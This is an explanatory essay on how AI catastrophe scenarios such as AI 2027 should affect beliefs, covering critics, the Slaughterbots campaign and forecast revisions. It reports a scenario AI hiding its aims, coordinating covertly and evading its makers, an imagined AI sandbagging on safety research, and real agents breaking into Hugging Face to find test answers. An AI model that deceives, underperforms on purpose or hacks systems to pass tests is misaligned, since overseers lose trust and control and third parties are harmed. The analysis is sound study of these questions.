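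Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. During a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody cited an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

This objection applies fully to *The Terminator*, whose makers were not trying to estimate anything, but only partly to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* gives ranges in its supporting documents and says it was not written to reach a particular ending. If so, the forecasters' beliefs about AI influenced the ending more than the needs of the plot did, and the scenario records what informed people expect. Readers can reasonably give the forecasters' judgement some weight, as they would if the same people had answered a survey, but it would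 deserve the same weight if they had written it on one page.

### How much a story should change a belief

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that writing out the whole picture sometimes makes them realise that a possibility is "more or less likely". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show when they would be right to change their estimate.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that building superintelligence with present methods would end in catastrophe. Of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to this reader, the claim is true in 100. In each world, a capable team tries to write a detailed catastrophe scenario in which experts can find no serious flaw. Suppose 90% of teams succeed where the claim is true, and 75% succeed where it is false, because plausible stories are not very hard to write. There are then 90 successful scenarios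 in the first group of worlds and 675 in the second. A reader who comes across one of them should raise their estimate from 10% to 90 in 765, or about 12%.

How much the scenario should change the reader's mind depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the scenario would be produced if the claim were true, divided by the probability if the claim were false. Here it is 90% divided by 75%, or 1.2. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 1.2 to 9. The table shows two other cases, and what the reader should conclude on learning that a team had tried to produce a scenario and failed.

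| Teams that succeed if the claim is true | Teams that succeed if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 2% |

The sceptic's argument assumes that the story would be exactly as easy to write whether the risk were large or small, in which case it should not change the reader's estimate. A story should raise that estimate only to the extent that it would have been harder to write if the risk were small. How moving or well written the story is should make no difference.

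A reader also needs to know about the failures. Teams that abandon a scenario because they can't make the plot coherent rarely publish an account of the attempt. If ten teams try independently, and each has a 30% chance of success in a world where the claim is false, at least one will succeed there about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). If the public sees only the successes, the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.03, and the published scenario provides almost no evidence for the claim.

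Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for *AI 2027*, but it is probably closer to 1.2 than to 3, because the team already thought the danger was serious and no comparable group of sceptics is known to have tried to write a catastrophe scenario and failed. Facts in the scenario, such as METR's finding that the tasks AI can complete are steadily getting longer, are evidence for readers who first learn them there, but readers who already knew them should not count them again.

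The same reasoning applies to hopeful stories. The AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny counts a policy as weak if it is hard to describe how the policy would succeed. This is a likelihood-ratio argument, and a reasonable one if success stories are easier to write for good policies than for bad ones. It would be more convincing if people who disliked a policy also tried to write a story in which it succeeds and reported how far they got.

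### What could make a scenario better evidence

Numbers support a story only if they could have contradicted it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to judge. *AI 2027* is much easier to check, because anyone can redo its calculation of when a superhuman coder arrives and compare it with new measurements. But that calculation is about how fast AI improves. The event in the story that matters most for a catastrophe is that Agent-4 develops its own aims and hides them, and *AI 2027* supports this with arguments about training instead of a calculation. Even if every date proved right, the evidence for rapid progress would be much stronger than the evidence for catastrophe.

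Review makes a scenario stronger evidence if the reviewers would have found any serious flaw. More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, including at least one prominent sceptic, but writers can receive a critic's comments and leave the plot unchanged. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter arrangement called adversarial collaboration. Rival schools of thought stake their reputations on negotiated bets about the issues that divide them, and keep scorecards so that neither side can ignore its losses. For a catastrophe scenario, the writers and their critics would agree in advance which step was the most doubtful and what observation would count against it.

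An exercise that ends in catastrophe is stronger evidence that catastrophe is likely if the players could easily have produced a harmless ending. The AI Futures Project's sessions are weak in this respect because the opening situation and the umpires already favour a bad ending. A better test would be to run the same game many times, half of them with umpires who think AI will be easy to control. If players lost control about as often with both kinds of umpire, their choices would be the likely cause. If the bad endings occurred only in games run by worried umpires, the results would reflect the umpires' views.

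Forecasters can also estimate how likely a scenario is, which a story does badly. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn thought of scenarios as "ersatz experience", a substitute for events nobody had lived through. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes how scenario planners and forecasters have come to distrust each other's methods. Planners believe there are too many possible futures to give any of them a probability, so they speak only of plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the two approaches.

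*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method from RAND and Metaculus, a forecasting website, for estimating the probability of steps in a scenario. Planners first write scenarios in the usual way. They break each one down into the forces that drive it and the early signs that it is happening, then turn the signs into questions with definite answers. Many forecasters estimate the answers, and the planners feed those estimates back into the scenarios, revising them when a question resolves in a surprising way. For *AI 2027*, a question might be whether an AI company will announce by a certain date that one of its systems deliberately underperformed on safety research. That would give a probability for one step, but nobody could check a forecast of the last step in time to use it.

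A simpler practice is to print the estimate beside the story. A Center on Long-Term Risk report on the misuse of advanced AI gives each scenario one rating for its likelihood and another for the chance of existential catastrophe if it happens, and adds a short example story. Readers then don't have to guess a number from the story. The ratings assume that the report's baseline future comes about, so they overstate the chance for anyone who doubts the baseline. For example, if a scenario has a 20% chance in the baseline future and that future has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 10%.

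### Possibility, gaps in plans and probability

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and "establish the feasibility of outcomes", but called them potentially very misleading as the main way of estimating a probability. A story can show that an outcome is feasible without showing how likely it is. It can also help find the weak point in somebody's plan.

A story doesn't show that something is possible unless readers have independent reasons to accept each step. The 1945 test in New Mexico proved that an atomic bomb would work. A story written in 1944 could not have proved this, because a writer can describe a bomb exploding whether or not it would work. But if each step is already known to be possible, a story that puts the steps in order may reveal a combination that nobody had considered. In the Californian example, people knew about earthquakes and floods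 but may not have connected them.

A story can expose a gap in an argument even if the story is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman mention a murder trial in which the defence tells a plausible story about how somebody else could have killed the victim. The defence does not have to show that the story is true, or even likely, because the prosecution has claimed that no reasonable doubt remains. A story can challenge claims about AI safety in the same way. In *AI 2027*, staff can check an AI's honesty only on questions they already know the answers to. If a company says that its tests would reveal a dishonest AI, this passage is a relevant objection, even if the scenario's Agent-4 never exists. The company then has to explain how it checks the other questions.

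*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting futures, so that officials can test policies against them. All five assume that the British government does nothing new. The futures overlap, since the real future is expected to contain elements of each, so adding up their probabilities would be meaningless. If a policy fails in three of the five, that can reveal a weakness in the policy, but it doesn't mean the policy has a 60% chance of failing.

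Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires knowing how often the gap would matter. For the honesty tests, that means how often AI systems trained in this way become dishonest, how often other checks would catch them, and how much harm one could do before somebody noticed. Experiments on existing systems can provide some of those figures, though with less confidence for systems that don't yet exist. The company can improve its tests without waiting for the figures, because the extra checks may be worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. A government deciding whether to halt AI research for a decade has more need of an estimate, because it would give up much more by halting and the case for doing so depends far more on which figure is right.

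## The charge that AI catastrophe is science fiction

People who don't want to act on a scenario can call it science fiction instead of arguing about how likely it is. Critics who use the label may mean that the events could not happen, that the fear of them came from films rather than evidence, or that serious analysts would not write a story. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a scenario might describe something possible but argue for it badly, and a warning that began in a novel might turn out to be true.

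### Whether the events could happen

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, wrote the fullest criticism of the events of *AI 2027*. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario: How realistic is it?*, he grants that the scenario is "conceivable" but objects that it doesn't explain how anybody built each new AI. Agent-2, for example, improves because three data centres produce training data day and night. Marcus says this works for mathematics, where a program can invent problems and check the answers, but nobody knows how to produce and check data about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones.

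Kokotajlo's team could answer that AI research is closer to mathematics than to war, because a researcher can run an experiment and measure whether the new model is better. That is a fair answer for the months when the AI is only improving itself, but a much weaker one for the later part of the story, when the AI outmanoeuvres two governments, because nobody can practise that thousands of times and mark the results.

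Marcus calls the account of Agent-3 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but its technical terms refer to real methods. "Neuralese recurrence" means an AI passes its internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next instead of writing its thoughts in words. Researchers at Meta published an experiment with a version of this in December 2024. "Iterated distillation and amplification" is a training method that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed years earlier. Many copies of an AI work on a question together, and trainers then teach a new version to reach the same answer quickly by itself. Marcus has a stronger case when he doubts that such methods would produce improvements as large and sudden as those in the story.

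Marcus also multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the story. He supposes that it needs eight critical steps, each independent and with a 5% chance, which gives a total chance of about 4 in 100 billion (0.05^8). He concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He calls 5% generous but does not derive it, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 50% a step, the total chance is about 0.4%, a hundred million times higher. The steps are also not independent, because an AI that is good at research would make the next AI easier to build.

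The calculation also counts a delay as a failure. Marcus writes that if excellent research agents do not arrive by the end of 2025, everything after them moves back. That would make the later events happen later, but it would not rule them out. He also says that he cannot promise AGI won't arrive within ten years, and that people are not prepared for it. So he is much more confident that the schedule is wrong than that there is no danger.

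The reviewer in Inference Magazine found the politics harder to believe than the technology. In the story, US officials are jubilant when Agent-5 offers them a decisive victory over China. He called this "extremely unrealistic", because governments with nuclear weapons know how dangerous an enemy becomes when it thinks it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. A disaster that depends on irresponsible leaders frightened him less than one that happened even though everybody acted sensibly would have. The reviewer's own historical example partly supports the scenario, though. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a brilliant man who did not want war, proposed that the United States should threaten it to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. Governments did not follow his advice.

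Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told the Irish Examiner that the world "is not science fiction" but a lot more complicated. She said a military could not simply fit a superintelligent computer into strategic documents it had spent 20 years compiling. Most fiction leaves out such bureaucratic obstacles, which would slow down an AI that needs officials' permission and cooperation but might do little to stop one that breaks into computers.

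### Where the fear came from

People often say that those who fear AI have watched *The Terminator* too many times. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, makes a subtler accusation in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), where she compares *AI 2027* to fan fiction. Amateur writers of fan fiction use characters and settings that somebody else invented, and can leave a lot unexplained because their readers already know the setting. Bender thinks Kokotajlo and his co-authors took their setting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from the Rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and are too deep in it to notice. She has nothing against fan fiction itself, but objects that they present theirs as original and as fact.

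A belief can be true wherever it came from. Someone who first heard about asteroid impacts in a cinema is still right that they happen. The origin does matter when readers rely on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed a scenario. If most of the 100 or more people who commented on drafts of *AI 2027* already shared its assumptions, their approval is much weaker evidence than the approval of 100 strangers to the subject. Even the sceptics on the list may have contributed little. Marcus, a named reviewer, says he read "a little piece of it in draft". Readers can therefore discount the agreement inside this community without discounting measurements that anyone can repeat, such as METR's.

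Opponents of autonomous weapons have faced the same accusation. Charli Carpenter, who helped run the "killer robots" survey, studied how science fiction relates to their campaign in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners and observed campaign events as a participant. She wrote that scholars often claim that popular culture affects international policy but rarely check the claim by observation.

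Campaigners who want governments to take them seriously have a reason to play down the influence of films, so it helps that Carpenter also watched them at work. They sometimes used fiction themselves. Her references include two 2014 posts by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, one titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". But other people supplied much of the imagery. According to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, media coverage of a United Nations meeting on these weapons in May 2014 repeatedly referred to science fiction and used a stock photograph of Terminators. American defence officials use such references too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* warns that this draws attention away from duller military uses of AI, such as processing data.

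Fiction may have influenced people who fear an AI catastrophe too. Yudkowsky, by his own account, once caught himself treating a novel as evidence.

### What a story allows its writers to skip

Marcus says *AI 2027* reads like a thriller but is "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him work out how the writing achieves its effect. When readers would expect to learn how Agent-3 works, the story moves to the White House, where the President has seen an early version of it in a briefing. The scene makes Agent-3 feel real without explaining it. A research paper announcing a new system could not do this, because reviewers would ask how the system was built.

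The team did much of the missing analysis in its supporting documents, and Marcus calls the one on superhuman coders "thoughtful". But he points out that only one of its three forecasts gives even a 50% chance that such a coder will exist by 2027. In the story, it exists by March 2027. His criticism still holds for the main text, which is the part most people read.

The scenario form also helped Marcus make his objections. The writers had to describe the steps between Agent-1 and Agent-2, and he could show that their description was thin. He would have preferred a decision tree, a diagram that gives the probability of each branch. A tree would reveal the gaps equally well, and a team could publish one next to its story.

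Marcus also thinks the story does harm. Companies such as OpenAI want investors to believe that AGI is close, and he calls scenarios like this one "practically marketing materials" for them. He expects the plot about Chinese rivalry to encourage hawks in America and China to spend more on the race. He offers no evidence that either has happened, though Vance's reasons for doubting that America could pause are consistent with the second worry. Mike Pearl makes a related complaint about investors and politicians who act on *AI 2027*, the Citrini memo and similar pieces. "Once again, AI people are letting a work of fiction seep into their brains," he wrote in *AI Speculative Fiction Trend Raises Concerns About Real-World Influence*.

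### Whether the label changes minds

Experiments suggest that calling a story fiction does little to make it less persuasive to people who read it, though critics presumably expect it to. Green and Brock found little overall difference in persuasion between students who were told a story was news and those who were told it was fiction. In a later article, *Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006), Green, Garst and colleagues again found that a text was about equally persuasive under either label, even though people read it more critically when they thought it was factual.

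If that applies to AI, Kokotajlo's team might have influenced readers just as much by presenting *AI 2027* as a short story, as Bender thinks honesty requires. Calling it a forecast might even have drawn more criticism. Bender's point about honesty would still stand, because readers ought to know what the writers are claiming, whether or not that changes how much the text influences them.

These experiments do not test the label as critics use it. In the laboratory, "fiction" was a neutral description at the top of a page that everyone had to read. When a famous executive calls a warning science fiction, he means that it is silly, and many people hear him before they have decided whether to read the warning. The label's main effect could be to stop them from reading it. The survey in which the words "killer robots" made no difference does not settle this either, since everyone in it answered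 the questions.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling an AI scenario science fiction makes people less likely to read it. Researchers could describe the same scenario to one group as a forecast by a former OpenAI researcher, to a second as a short story, and to a third as a forecast that a well-known expert has dismissed as science fiction. They could then let people choose whether to read it and count how many in each group chose not to.

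### The case of *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell made the film *Slaughterbots* partly to replace the Terminator as the public's image of autonomous weapons. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell 2022) describes his 2015 address to diplomats in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. He told them that AI would make weapons small and cheap. A flying drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and one shipping container might hold a million of them. That July, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. But journalists kept illustrating the subject with Terminators, which Russell thought misled people into regarding the weapons as science fiction.

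Russell decided the public needed a different picture. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the film, and he showed it at the convention's meeting in November 2017. In one part, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone to an audience. In the other, unidentified attackers use such drones to kill members of Congress and university students.

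The Russian ambassador responded to Russell's presentation by angrily asking, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" He said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners at Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners had made this easier to say by estimating 20 to 30 years themselves. Russell's colleagues in robotics had told him it would take 18 months at most. Many AI researchers who saw the film thought the company's sales presentation was real.

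Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, published his rebuttal in IEEE Spectrum that December. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. By then it had more than 2 million views. As Mind Matters (2018) reported, Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He disputed four assumptions about how people would use it:

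- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defence against them.
- Governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could organise large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these four claims ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". His charge is more careful than the Russian ambassador's because he said exactly which parts he considered fictional. The claims are about governments, armies and terrorists, so a demonstration of a working drone cannot settle them.

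*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes an article in which the film's defenders answered that, because autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, a few people could launch an almost unlimited number. They also disputed Scharre's claim about production, citing the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that a manufacturer was already making in quantity. The example shows that armies will buy small lethal drones in bulk, but not that they will use them for massacres. The Switchblade also needs an operator, who watches a video feed and guides it to its target.

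Russell had already addressed terrorists when Crowder (2017) interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty against them works because it prevents mass production. Crowder replied that a ban on armies would be fairly simple to enforce, but that keeping such drones from civilians would be harder. Russell's comparison partly answers this, because an attacker who has to build drones one at a time cannot launch thousands. It is a weaker answer for attackers who can adapt drones that shops sell for other purposes.

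Some of the premise soon looked less fictional. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report that said Turkish Kargu drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a forum post about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts, describes armies using $500 drones that carry explosives. However, people still pilot many such drones, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) notes that public information often does not show how much control a person had over a particular attack. No terrorist group is known to have carried out an attack like those in the film, so Scharre's doubts about terrorists remain reasonable.

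The treaty campaign has gained supporters but has not produced a treaty. The convention works by consensus, and another round of talks failed in 2021 because the United States and Russia, with some support from other countries, thought a ban unnecessary. Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in early 2022. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn said in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 members, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

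The conference still did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this decision a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity.

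Nobody can say how much of the growth in support came from the film, because the war in Ukraine and years of lobbying happened in the same period. Russell noticed that pictures from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced Terminators in the news. But disbelief in the weapons was mostly not why governments blocked a treaty. Russell suspected that the Americans and British disliked his 2015 presentation because they wanted to keep their military advantage. A government that expects to win with a weapon has more reason to refuse a ban once it believes the weapon will work.

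### When the fiction came first

Defenders of alarming stories often cite H. G. Wells. In *The World Set Free* (1914), aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities, 31 years before Hiroshima. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

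The case shows that an idea can be true even though it appeared in a novel, and that an eminent expert can be wrong to dismiss one. But Wells took the idea from the chemist Frederick Soddy, whose lectures on radium had described the enormous energy inside atoms. Szilard's chain reaction depended on the neutron, which physicists discovered only in 1932. The novel gave Szilard a vivid idea of the consequences, and he acted on it by keeping his work secret.

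H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), but he was right about little else in the book. His bombs go on exploding for weeks instead of destroying a city in an instant, and the war ends with a world government. His other novels include an invisible man, a substance that blocks gravity and an invasion from Mars. People remember the atomic bombs because they came true. To find out how good novelists are at foreseeing dangers, someone would have to list all the disasters in the novels of a period, without knowing which had happened, and then count how many did. If 500 writers each invented a weapon and only one in a hundred came true, there would still be five examples to quote.

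Rutherford's mistake has the same limitation as evidence. Experts who dismissed perpetual motion machines were right, but their stories are rarely retold. Szilard's case is a reason to check the physics before rejecting an idea from a novel, which physicists in the 1930s could do with a few years of experiments. There is no comparable experiment for the claim that a superintelligent AI would turn against its makers.

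### The charge after the incidents of 2026

Engagious' August focus groups suggest that some people may have dropped the charge after hearing about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Marcus, who had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, was drawing attention to the number of incidents with AI agents.

Three prominent sceptics, Huang, Trump and Vance, still dismissed the warnings of catastrophe in September, after the attack had become public. They could do so without denying the attack, because they were talking about the end of humanity, whereas the agents had broken into a website to look for the answers to a test.

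The attack does weaken one of Marcus's earlier objections. He wrote in 2025 that training had not given any existing model drives "in any deep sense", and he treated the drives in *AI 2027* as storytelling. The agents in July did not need hatred or ambition to do damage, because they had a test to pass and breaking into another company's computers looked like a way to pass it. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 also coordinate without their makers' knowledge, but they are pursuing and hiding long-term aims of their own. The reports on Hugging Face did not establish that the real agents had such aims.

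## What happens when a scenario names one path and one date

Someone who accepts that AI agents broke into Hugging Face can still dismiss *AI 2027* if its events don't happen on schedule. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much later the forecasters' median years are than the modal year in the title.

### Modal and median years

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of AGI.

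| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46%, thinly spread | |

Suppose a forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027, meaning that no other single year has as high a chance. Her median year is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 70% chance that it will end without AGI. The median is later because AGI might take decades, and the small chances for all those later years add up.

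If 2027 ends without AGI, she has to scale the remaining 70% up to 100%. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2028 a 20% chance and 2029 about 14%, so her most likely year becomes 2028 and her median moves past 2029. Outsiders will think she has postponed her prediction, although she has only followed the rules of probability. They do have a reason to trust her a little less. A sceptic who gave AGI a 2% chance by the end of 2027 gave what happened a 98% chance, while she gave it 70%. Somebody who had trusted them equally should now give the sceptic's view a probability of about 58% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70)).

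Writing a scenario one step at a time can produce even earlier dates. For example, a story might have three steps, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely length for every step will finish the story in three years, but the chance that all three steps go that quickly is 12.5%, and the median total is six years. Kokotajlo's team avoids this mistake by using "modal year" for the most likely year of a milestone, but any story that always takes the most likely next step will tend to finish too early.

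### Later and later dates, to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median years Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table covers their estimates from the start of work on the scenario to January 2026.

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
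|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

For most of the time the team was writing, 2027 was both Kokotajlo's median and his modal year. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031 or later throughout, so the title "AI 2027" fitted Kokotajlo's views better than Lifland's.

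In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements since April had moved its results by roughly three to five years. Newspapers covered the change in January. The *Guardian* article, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted, had a headline about an expert delaying his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, nearly everyone dies in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030. The *Independent* got that date right and quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that his estimates had already been later than 2027 when he published.

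The forecasters had moved their dates back, as newspapers reported, but the AI Futures Project objected that the coverage compared the old modal year with a new median, which makes the change look bigger. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years, but comparing his old mode of 2027 with his new median of December 2030 suggests a delay of about three and a half. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a result based on Lifland's assumptions, which the group's website showed by default.

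The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. The note explaining that 2027 was a modal year had already been on the *AI 2027* site since 22 November, but it reached only people who went back to the site and did not prevent the headlines.

### The critique of the timeline calculation

In 2025, well before the headlines, a blogger known as titotal examined the team's model behind the date in detail and objected particularly to its assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon would be easier than the last.

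The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. The scenario's 12 doublings take about 23 months, but infinitely many would take less than 27 (4 ÷ 0.15). The formula therefore gives AI an unlimited time horizon by about the middle of 2027, however demanding a definition of "superhuman coder" the team had chosen. The starting measurement hardly matters. If AI had begun with a horizon of 15 minutes instead of 30, the date would be about two and a half weeks later.

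The team agreed that a graph it had shared on social media did not show a typical run of its model, and it dropped one of its arguments for expecting the doublings to speed up. It also accepted that its forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, did not fit well with its forecasts of time horizons. It defended other choices, such as guessing the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, as better than making no estimate. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

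The critique was about how fast AI will improve, so someone who accepts all of it has a good reason to expect a superhuman coder later, but no reason to think such a system would be safe. It also shows that the model turned the team's belief in accelerating progress into a date, so a reader who did not share the belief had little reason to accept the date.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each numerical prediction, they measured progress as a share of the predicted pace. Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of that pace, and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. They later added that data up to July 2026 suggested about 75%.

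The scenario's predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On METR's time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace implied by a typical run of the team's model, but only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, which showed faster progress than the team had forecast.

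The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the lower figures, which were less flattering to them, and published a spreadsheet so others could check the grades.

The blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. By the team's own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research had reached only 17% of the prediction, and much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centres. A team member replied that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. High revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but everything in the story after March 2027 depends on AI speeding up research.

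### Earlier dates again

In April 2026, the forecasters began to move their estimates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new medians for the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised measurements had shown faster growth, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

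In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) again moved their median dates for the arrival of the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their ranges differed much more. Kokotajlo thought there was an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

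The biggest change came in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than its historical rate, a speedup that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They now all expected that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

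If METR's estimate is right, the group's model had failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. They published their post quickly because they thought it was urgent. It listed several methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The research speed-up had been the weakest part of the scenario's record, but within months the same group considered it ahead of schedule. Either the speed-up jumped during 2026 or at least one of the estimates is unreliable.

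The newest one is open to doubt. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report as commercially sensitive, and OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

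He also distrusts the survey figures that he and others had used to explain the rest. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubted its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

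### False alarms and trust

A person who follows only the headlines has seen the same forecasters delay their dates in January 2026 and bring them forward in November. The day after the November post, Wennerberg (2026) opened *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* by noting that the "prophets of doom" had updated their timelines. He believed they were sincere but said that few people outside their community took them very seriously.

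Weather forecasters have better evidence of how failed warnings affect trust, because they issue many warnings and can check each one. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is consistent with people no longer taking shelter after too many false warnings, although the researchers counted casualties and did not observe people's decisions.

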